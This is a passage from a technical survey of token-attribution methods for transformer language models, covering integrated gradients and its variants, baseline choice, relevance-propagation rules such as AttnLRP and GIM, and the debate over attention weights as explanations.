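Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem by collecting gradients along a path instead of at a single point. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, a neutral input in which the information is supposed to be missing, and runs in a straight line to the real input *x*. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the input is $x' + \alpha(x-x')$. As $\alpha$ increases, each token's embedding changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

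$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\cdot \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output, $f(x)-f(x')$. Integrating the right side gives one term per token, and that term is the token's integrated-gradients score:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

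The scores therefore add up to the difference between the output for the real prompt and the output for the baseline.

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. With four steps, each evaluated at its midpoint, the calculation is:

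| Fraction of the path | *x* | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5/8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 1.75 | 0 |

The average is again 0.5 and the score is 1. For the two redundant tokens, the derivative at fraction $\alpha$ is $1-\alpha$, which averages 0.5, so each token scores 0.5, as it did with SHAP.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is identical to gradient × input for networks where multiplying all inputs by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. ReLU networks without added constants have this property, but transformers don't, because of softmax and normalisation.

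### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they distrusted experiments. If altering the important pixels of an image changes a classifier's output, the cause may be that the pixels mattered, but it may also be that the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Every test they could think of confused faults in the altered data, the model and the attribution method. They therefore proposed properties that any good method should have:

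- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must have a nonzero score. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.
- *Completeness*: the scores must add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give equal outputs for every input must get equal scores.

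The saturation example shows that plain gradients violate sensitivity. Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity because it satisfies completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the whole change in the output.

To illustrate implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same function in different ways:

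$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

When $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, both output 1. The table gives the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$, using a baseline of zero for methods that need one. DeepLIFT replaces derivatives inside the network with ratios of differences from the baseline.

| Method | Scores for *f* | Scores for *g* |
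|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Integrated gradients is both invariant and complete. DeepLIFT is complete but not invariant, and gradient × input is invariant, but its scores add up to 2, so it is not complete.

Implementation invariance is desirable because training can produce different weights for the same function, and those differences shouldn't affect the explanation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without this axiom, the scores could contain information about the architecture. But an invariant method also can't distinguish between two networks that reach the same answers by different computations. If a faithful explanation has to reflect *how* a model reached its prediction, implementation invariance limits how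 faithful the explanation can be.

The axioms also don't single out one method. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only methods built on paths like these always satisfy completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and linearity. (Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.) The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averages over several paths can do so too, and the Shapley value is one of these averages. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input along the whole path, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey add that such uniqueness results fix the class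 of methods in advance, and cite an impossibility theorem showing that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Checking completeness and choosing the number of steps

Completeness provides a simple test of the numerical calculation. If the "Germany" logit is 14 for the Berlin prompt and 2 for the baseline, the nine scores should add up to 12. A total of 11.7 leaves a gap of 0.3, or 2.5% of the difference. A total of 9 means the calculation needs more steps. The explained output must remain the "Germany" logit along the whole path, even where the model would predict something else.

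Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, though a highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000. A sensible procedure is to start with about 50 steps and double the number until the gap falls below 5%. When the prompt and the baseline produce nearly equal outputs, the percentage is meaningless and the absolute gap is a better guide.

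The score also depends on where in each step the gradient is evaluated. The original formula uses the end of each step rather than its midpoint. In the saturation example, this gives a score of 0.80 with five steps, 0.95 with 21 and 0.99 with 101. The four midpoint steps gave exactly 1 only because the bend in the function fell on the boundary between two steps.

A small gap means that the sum is close to the integral, but the scores may still be unfaithful. Completeness is a single equation with as many unknowns as there are tokens, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) compares step counts for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the gap from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability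 when the top-scored words are removed, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

Extra steps also don't remove noise from stretches of the path where the output barely changes. The tokens' terms there must add up to nearly zero, but large positive and negative terms can cancel in the sum and still end up in the individual scores. Wang and colleagues describe a variant, Split Integrated Gradients, which stops integrating once the output has covered a chosen fraction of its rise. The scores then account for only that fraction of the change.

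### Choosing a baseline for text

An integrated-gradients score describes a comparison with a baseline, so different baselines can give different but equally correct scores. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Similarly, if the baseline for the Berlin prompt were the same sentence with "Paris" in place of "Berlin", every other token would score 0, and "Berlin" would get the whole difference between the "Germany" logits for the two prompts.

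Users who want to know how the whole prompt contributed need a baseline that carries no information. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, which is a valid input and looks empty to people. They recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. This is easier with probabilities than with logits, which have no natural zero.

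Text has no equally obvious baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zeros, padding, a mask token and the average embedding. A space is another option.

| Baseline for each token | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | Simple, and needs no special token | Corresponds to no token |
| Padding token | Exists in many models as a filler | Its embedding may be untrained |
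| Space | An ordinary token that the model knows | Long runs of spaces are unusual text |
| Average embedding | Favours no particular word | Corresponds to no token |
| Mask token | Trained to stand for a missing word | Most text-generating models have none |

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so an embedding of length zero should represent a word with no importance. Enguehard objects that the zero vector, or an untrained padding embedding, could lie close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning. In tests on BERT and two similar models, integrated gradients did much better with the mask token as the baseline than with padding.

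That solution isn't available for GPT-2 or most later text generators, which are trained to predict the next token, without masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens anywhere in the text and so learns to treat the mask embedding as missing information. The paper argues that ordinary next-token models don't learn to treat zeros or padding this way.

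Software defaults can hide the choice of baseline. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the default baseline of Captum, an attribution library, for integrated gradients. For a related method, its baseline replaces every token with token 0 in the vocabulary, which for GPT-2 is the exclamation mark and therefore not a neutral baseline.

Averaging over many baselines makes the scores depend less on any one of them. The expected-gradients method, which Wang and colleagues describe, draws baselines from a dataset and computes the gradient at one random point on the path from each baseline to the real input. For a prompt, the baselines could be other texts of the same length, and the scores would then be relative to typical text rather than empty text.

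Special tokens are usually the same in the baseline and the real prompt. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero, so these tokens score zero regardless of the gradient.

### Points on the path that match no word

Moving the embedding of "Berlin" halfway to a vector of zeros usually produces a vector that matches no word, whereas moving a photograph halfway to black just produces a darker photograph. The language model never saw such vectors in training, so its gradients there may be poor evidence of how it processes real text.

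*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight path with one that passes close to real words. Starting from the input word's embedding, the algorithm picks an anchor word from its nearest neighbours. It adjusts any coordinates of the anchor that don't lie between those of the current word and the baseline, uses the result as the next point on the path, and repeats the search from the anchor word. The adjustment keeps every coordinate moving in one direction, which the numerical integration requires. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and the other picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range.

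They tested the method on three BERT-type models and three sets of film reviews, using padding as the baseline. The method did better than ordinary integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. With the smallest model on one dataset, the average distance from the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227, and removing the top-scored words lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 1.26 instead of 0.95. But closeness to real words correlated only weakly with the log-probability result, with an average correlation of 0.32 across all nine combinations.

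Enguehard's results cast more doubt on the explanation. With the mask token as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients produced a larger drop in log-probability than the discretised method in all nine combinations. A good baseline seems to have mattered more than staying close to real words, at least for these models. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) still uses non-linear paths, and reports better results than existing methods on almost all its measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

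Enguehard identifies a different weakness of the straight path. It changes every word at once, so the sentences in between may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It had a larger drop in log-probability than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations.

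There is a simpler way to see what this method computes. Let $\bar{x}^{i}$ be the sentence with word *i* masked. Completeness now holds separately for each word:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{i})$$

In the sequential method, a word's exact score before the final rescaling is the change in the output when a mask replaces that word. This is leave-one-out with a mask, which needs only one forward pass per word plus one for the original prompt. The integral also gives a score for each embedding dimension, but summing the dimensions discards that detail. Like leave-one-out, the method gives two redundant words a score of zero, because masking either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Its good results may be partly due to the tests, which also mask words.

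### SmoothGrad

Gradients can vary sharply between nearly identical inputs, so a score computed at one point may be partly noise. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the embeddings, computes the gradient for each of *n* noisy copies, and averages:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_i} f(x+\epsilon_j)$$

Each $\epsilon_j$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The result still measures sensitivity, but over a neighbourhood instead of at a single point.

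SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise reaches beyond the flat region. In the ReLU example at $x=2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never takes the input below 1, so the average gradient remains zero. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the derivative is 1, so the average is about 0.16. The result depends on the noise level, and in text, more noise produces more embeddings that match no word.

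### Cost and recent results

The compute required depends mainly on the number of gradient computations, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass. The table assumes one token per word.

| Method | 9-token prompt | 2,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency or gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Sequential integrated gradients, 10 steps per token | 90 | 20,000 |

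The completeness check adds at most two forward passes to integrated gradients. The discretised method needs about as many gradient computations as the ordinary one, but it must also search for anchor words. The steps of a straight path don't depend on one another, so a computer with enough memory can process many at once.

In recent comparisons, integrated gradients is usually the strongest of these methods but not the strongest overall. *GrAInS* (2025) found it more reliable than plain gradients and SmoothGrad for language and vision-language models. Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that plain gradients did about as well as random scores. Integrated gradients did better, but not as well as their own method or a simple average of attention weights.

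## Changing the backward pass to suit transformers

Integrated gradients improves on the plain gradient by computing it at many inputs. Relevance propagation instead uses a single backward pass, at the real prompt, and replaces the derivatives of the steps that most distort the gradient. In a transformer, these steps are mainly normalisation, softmax and the multiplications inside attention. In removal tests on language models from 2024, the best relevance propagation methods did much better than gradient × input or integrated gradients.

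### Relevance and conservation

Relevance propagation starts with the value of the explained output, such as the "Germany" logit, and distributes it backward through the network to the embeddings. The share that each number in a layer receives is its relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the method's principle as conservation, meaning that the shares in every layer add up to the predicted logit. Completeness requires this only of the final scores.

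For a linear layer, the standard method is the epsilon rule. If input $x_i$ contributes $x_iw_{ij}$ to neuron *j*, and the neuron's value $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and two inputs that contribute 6 and −2, so its value is 4. The inputs then receive relevances of 12 and −4. The small number $\varepsilon$, which has the same sign as $z_j$, keeps the shares from growing too large when contributions nearly cancel. Without $\varepsilon$, contributions of 6 and −5.99 would produce shares of 600 and −599 times the neuron's relevance. However, $\varepsilon$ absorbs a little of the relevance, as does any constant that the layer adds.

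With $\varepsilon=0$, this is just gradient × input. If the relevance of each neuron is $z_j\,\partial f/\partial z_j$, then $z_j$ cancels:

$$R_i = x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A program therefore needs to change the derivatives only at steps other than the linear layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form of relevance propagation, which runs one backward pass with the modified derivatives and then multiplies the result by the input.

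One simple change applies to the nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer. The function turns one number *x* into one number *g*(*x*), so all the relevance of the output must go to that single input. To do this, the backward pass uses *g*(*x*)/*x* in place of the derivative *g*′(*x*). The two are equal for ReLU but differ for the smoother functions in most current language models.

### Freezing attention weights and normalisation

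Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient × input violates conservation in two parts of a transformer. The worse violation occurs in normalisation. If normalisation turns the vector *x* into *y*, the total relevance before and after it is related by

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\epsilon+\operatorname{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

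where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the total gets through. This happens because normalisation cancels changes in the vector's overall size. Gradient × input estimates the effect of shrinking the vector to zero from the effect of shrinking it slightly, and shrinking it slightly changes almost nothing. The individual shares can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

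The second violation is in attention, where the prompt affects both the attention weights and the values they multiply. Gradient × input attributes the whole product to each factor, just as it gave each input a score of 1 when $x_1x_2=1$.

Ali and colleagues solved both problems by treating the attention weights, and the number by which normalisation divides, as constants during the backward pass. Attention and normalisation then become linear, so ordinary gradient × input conserves relevance in them. Implementing this takes a few calls that mark these quantities as constant, and the modified method is at least as fast as the original.

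To test the scores, they started with a text made entirely of unknown-word markers, restored the real tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and averaged the probability of the correct class as the tokens were restored. Across their seven text-classification datasets, gradient × input averaged 0.71. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.72, freezing only normalisation to 0.76, and freezing both to 0.77, so nearly all the benefit came from freezing normalisation. On one of the two film-review datasets, freezing attention alone made the scores slightly worse.

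Freezing attention can also hide some of a token's influence. Suppose the position of "of" in the Berlin prompt has already received information from "capital" and uses it only to direct attention to "Berlin". That influence runs through the attention weights, so if they are treated as constants, the method attributes none of it to "capital".

### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps normalisation frozen but introduces two rules that let relevance flow through the attention weights.

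The first splits the relevance of a product equally among its factors. A product is zero whenever any of its factors is zero, so with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value gives every factor the same share. If $O_{jp}$ is the sum over *i* of attention weight $A_{ji}$ times value $V_{ip}$, each term's relevance is divided in half:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

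The values receive the other half by the same formula, summed over *j* instead of *p*. Without the 2, the factors would together receive twice the relevance of the output. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys.

The second rule carries relevance from the attention weights $s_i$ back through softmax to the attention scores $a_i$, the numbers that softmax turns into weights:

$$R(a_i) = a_i\Bigl(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_k R(s_k)\Bigr)$$

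This rule doesn't pass on all the relevance. Even if every attention score is zero, softmax gives each of *N* positions a weight of 1/*N*, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that no input should get credit for this default. They assign the missing relevance to a hidden constant. Passing all the relevance to the inputs is risky because an attention score of zero may receive some, and the next step back then divides by that zero. In an example with LLaMA 2, two earlier rules that did this produced relevances of up to about $10^{15}$ in size, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

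The main tests used models from 2022 and 2023. On LLaMA 2 7B, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with zeros, starting with the lowest-scored tokens in one run and the highest-scored in another. They plotted the predicted logit for each run and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means that the method better separated the tokens that mattered from those that didn't.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
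|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Ali and colleagues' frozen attention | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

They also checked how often the highest-scored token was part of the correct answer in a reading-comprehension test, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. For Flan-T5-XL, it was in 94% of cases with AttnLRP and 91% with frozen attention. For Mixtral 8x7b, the figures were 96% and 50%. Each Mixtral layer has several feed-forward networks and uses another softmax to choose and weight a few of them for each token. These networks also multiply computed quantities together. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap to these extra nonlinearities, so much of AttnLRP's advantage may come from its rules for parts of the network outside attention.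 According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Ali and colleagues' implementation applied special rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers.

AttnLRP takes little compute. With a standard memory-saving technique, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of prompt length. The backward pass also assigns relevance to every internal neuron.

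### When two tokens carry the same information

Attention has a redundancy problem similar to the one in leave-one-out. Suppose a prompt mentions Berlin twice and a head attends equally to both mentions. Each mention has an attention score of 2 and a value of 1, and a third position has a score of −2 and a value of 0. Softmax turns the scores into weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, so the head's output *o* is about 0.991.

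If we remove the first position, softmax transfers most of its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output falls by only 0.009. The same happens if we remove only the second position, but if we remove both, the output falls to zero. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, call this compensation attention self-repair.

Gradients suffer from it too. The derivative of the output with respect to an attention score is

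$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_i} = s_i\,(v_i - o)$$

For the first position this is 0.495 × (1 − 0.991), or about 0.0045. When the positions with most of the weight have similar values, the output is close to each of those values and the derivative is nearly zero.

The values don't have this problem, because the derivative of the output with respect to each value is its attention weight. Each mention of Berlin therefore still gets credit of 0.495 for the information it supplies. The missing credit is for whatever made the head attend to those mentions, which affects the output through the queries and keys.

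AttnLRP doesn't recover this credit. In the example, its product rule sends half the output's relevance, about 0.495, to the attention weights. Its softmax rule then passes only 0.018 of that to the three attention scores and assigns the rest to the hidden constant.

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in real models by ablating a head's two largest attention scores, separately and then together. In LLaMA-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They measured the effects within the attention layer so that later layers could not compensate.

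They argue that a method should credit both tokens even if removing either one alone has little effect. If two soldiers in a firing squad each fire a fatal shot, both are responsible, even though either shot alone would have killed the prisoner. But a component that would become active only if another were removed should get no credit, because it played no part in the actual prediction.

### GIM

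Edin and colleagues' method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass without changing the model's predictions. First, it freezes normalisation, as Ali and colleagues did. Second, it divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, which is AttnLRP's equal split. This applies to attention weights times values, queries times keys, and the product of the two branches in the gated feed-forward layers found in many recent models. The third change is new and addresses self-repair. Before taking the derivative of softmax, GIM recomputes it at a higher temperature, dividing the attention scores by a number *T* greater than 1 to make the weights more even.

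| Quantity in the example | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 |
| Output computed from them | 0.991 | 0.937 |
| Derivative for the first attention score | 0.0045 | 0.030 |

The derivative is more than six times larger at a temperature of 2. (It is 0.015 if the program also includes the factor 1/*T* from dividing the scores.) The derivative is still tiny compared with the drop of 0.991 when both mentions disappear. The third position's derivative grows by the same factor, so the ranking of the three attention scores doesn't change in this example. Raising the temperature makes where the head attends count for more relative to the rest of the network.

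Edin and colleagues tested GIM on two sizes of Gemma-2, three of LLaMA-3 and two of Qwen-2.5, all from 2024. The six datasets covered question answering, fact-checking, sentiment and hate speech. They measured comprehensiveness, which should be high, and sufficiency, which should be low, by replacing tokens with spaces. GIM had the best result in most combinations of model and dataset. The table covers two of the datasets, FEVER (fact-checking) and Twitter sentiment. It gives averages over the five LLaMA and Qwen models because Edin and colleagues did not run AttnLRP on Gemma.

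| Method | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency | Twitter, comprehensiveness | Twitter, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Ali and colleagues' frozen attention | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| GIM | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

AttnLRP and GIM score almost the same, well above the other methods. Ali and colleagues' method clearly beat gradient × input on the 2022 classifiers, but here it has slightly lower comprehensiveness than gradient × input. This may be partly because their method doesn't correct for the products in gated feed-forward layers.

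GIM's ablation study tests the changes by adding them to gradient × input in different combinations. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on FEVER, comprehensiveness was 0.39 for plain gradient × input and 0.40 with the division by 2. Freezing normalisation as well raised it to 0.60, and the higher temperature added only another 0.02. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the first two changes raised comprehensiveness from 0.43 to 0.62, but the higher temperature lowered it to 0.51. Edin and colleagues could not explain the drop, though they noticed that this model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others'.

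So most of GIM's improvement comes from the two changes it borrows from earlier methods. The temperature helped most models, but Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it affects the backward pass in several ways and they can't prove it helps by countering self-repair. They also chose the temperature of 2 using Gemma-2 2B on two of the six test datasets, which slightly favours GIM in those cases.

### The order of multiplication

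*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues against splitting relevance equally among the factors of a product. Its example is the function $x_1x_2x_3$, which outputs 24 for inputs 2, 3 and 4.

Suppose a program multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then multiplies the result by $x_3$. In the backward pass, $x_3$ gets half of 24, which is 12. The other 12 goes to the product $x_1x_2$, and its two factors get 6 each. If the program multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 instead.

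| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The function is the same in both cases, so equal splitting violates implementation invariance. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients don't depend on the order, and both treat the three inputs alike. Gradient × input gives 24 to each input, which matches leave-one-out exactly here, and the halving breaks that match. But these scores add up to 72, three times the output, so no method that conserves relevance can reproduce leave-one-out's values on this function. A conserving method that gave 8 to each input would still agree with leave-one-out about their relative importance.

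You et al. also demonstrated the problem in a trained network. They removed softmax from attention, so that queries, keys and values form a plain product that a program can evaluate in either order. Two versions of a small image classifier that differed only in this order produced identical outputs, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention applies softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents a program from regrouping them, so this experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects real language models.

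### Which yardstick should count

The second experiment by You and colleagues used BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews from two datasets, SST and IMDB. They compared each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, which they computed by hiding one token at a time from the attention mechanism. They also ran a cumulative removal test like the one for LLaMA 2 and reported the area between the two curves.

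| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal test | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, frozen attention agreed with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP did. The difference almost disappeared on IMDB, perhaps because longer reviews contain more words that depend on one another. In the insertion and deletion tests by You et al., AttnLRP did better only on SST, and only narrowly, although they describe it as the better method in those tests.

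To find the source of the disagreement, they switched off AttnLRP's softmax rule in some layers and kept it in others. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when they switched it off in the middle and later layers, while in earlier layers AttnLRP's treatment of attention could be more useful. They suggest the rule fails when attention scores are large but similar, because the weights are then nearly equal and the derivative is small, even though removing an input could change the output a lot.

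But leave-one-out is a questionable standard. If it identified the tokens that a prediction depends on, it should have done well in the removal test, but its result on IMDB was less than half that of either relevance method. A likely reason is that film reviews are repetitive and leave-one-out gives redundant words low scores. A cumulative test eventually removes all of those words, so it favors methods that ranked them highly. A method that matched leave-one-out perfectly would also underrate redundant words, which is the problem GIM tries to correct.

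The better test depends on what the user wants to know. Leave-one-out is by definition the right test for predicting the effect of deleting one token, and for a short prompt it is simpler to compute directly than to approximate. Cumulative removal is the better test for finding the set of tokens that supports a prediction, which is probably the more common purpose. AttnLRP and GIM have the strongest evidence on that test for recent text generators. But none of these experiments compares frozen attention with AttnLRP's softmax rule in a recent generator while keeping everything else the same, so frozen attention combined with AttnLRP's other rules could do as well. Achtibat and colleagues recommend that combination for image transformers when speed matters.

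### Positions and new architectures

The order of the tokens in a prompt also affects the prediction. Some models add a position vector to each embedding, and many newer ones rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues point out in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier versions of relevance propagation ignore positional information. When a model adds position vectors, some of the relevance belongs to them, and a method that discards it breaks conservation.

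The method divides relevance between an embedding and its position vector in proportion to what each contributes to their sum. When the model encodes position by rotation, the method assigns to position half the relevance of the rotated queries and half that of the rotated keys in every layer. Each token's score is the sum of its positive relevance from embedding and position, so the method can't show that a token counted against the prediction.

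The gains over AttnLRP are modest. Bakish and colleagues used the same kind of test as Ali and colleagues, in which a higher average is better. For LLaMA 3 8B, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. Surprisingly, positional relevance alone scored almost as high, at 0.374 and 0.557. The score also depends on how the relevance is added up. With LLaMA 2 7B on film reviews, the full method scored 0.796 and AttnLRP 0.779, but the full method fell to 0.759 when positive positional relevance was no longer collected separately in each layer.

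To use any of these methods, programmers have usually had to write rules for each kind of layer and adapt them to each new model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It follows the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients, but this record often lacks numbers that relevance propagation needs. For example, both derivatives of a sum are 1, so the software doesn't store the two numbers it added, but the relevance rule needs them to calculate each one's share of the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones such a step until it has recovered the missing numbers from operations further back.

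DynamicLRP's rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures without model-specific code. The architectures included Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and Mamba, a language-model design without attention. In a reading-comprehension test, the highest-scored token belonged to the answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. Lee and Millan Arias describe the method as practical for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The objection raised by You and colleagues presumably also applies to DynamicLRP's scores, because the method works on single operations and two programmers may write the same layer with its multiplications in a different order.

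## Vector-based scores within a layer and across layers

An attention weight determines how much of a vector the model takes, but it doesn't reflect how long that vector is or what it contains. Attention weights are therefore incomplete as attribution scores, even though they are positive, add up to 1, and are already computed by the model. For example, if the position of "of" in the Berlin prompt gives "Berlin" a weight of 0.6, "Berlin" does not necessarily account for 60% of the prediction. Vector-based methods grew out of attempts to include the missing information.

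### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of the network's hidden vectors just before the prediction. They reasoned that if these weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the prediction.

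Neither was consistently true. Across their datasets, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, and the correlation with leave-one-out was similar. In simpler networks, where each hidden vector depended on only one word, the correlation with gradients was 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that the mixing of information between words is part of the problem. A recurrent network's hidden vector at one word also contains information from its neighbours, so a large weight on that position isn't necessarily a large weight on that word.

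Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but alternative weights that highlighted "was" also gave an output of 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Many weightings give the same answer, which is unsurprising because an average review in one dataset has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

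They proposed four tests of their own:

- They forced all the weights to be equal. On one news dataset, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention had little to explain there.
- They retrained the same network from different random starting points. For one class of medical records, this alone changed the weights considerably, which makes the alternative weights for that class less impressive.
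- They trained a whole network to copy the original's predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, the weights reached 58% of the maximum possible divergence without any loss of accuracy.
- They gave fixed weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with those of an adversarial network.

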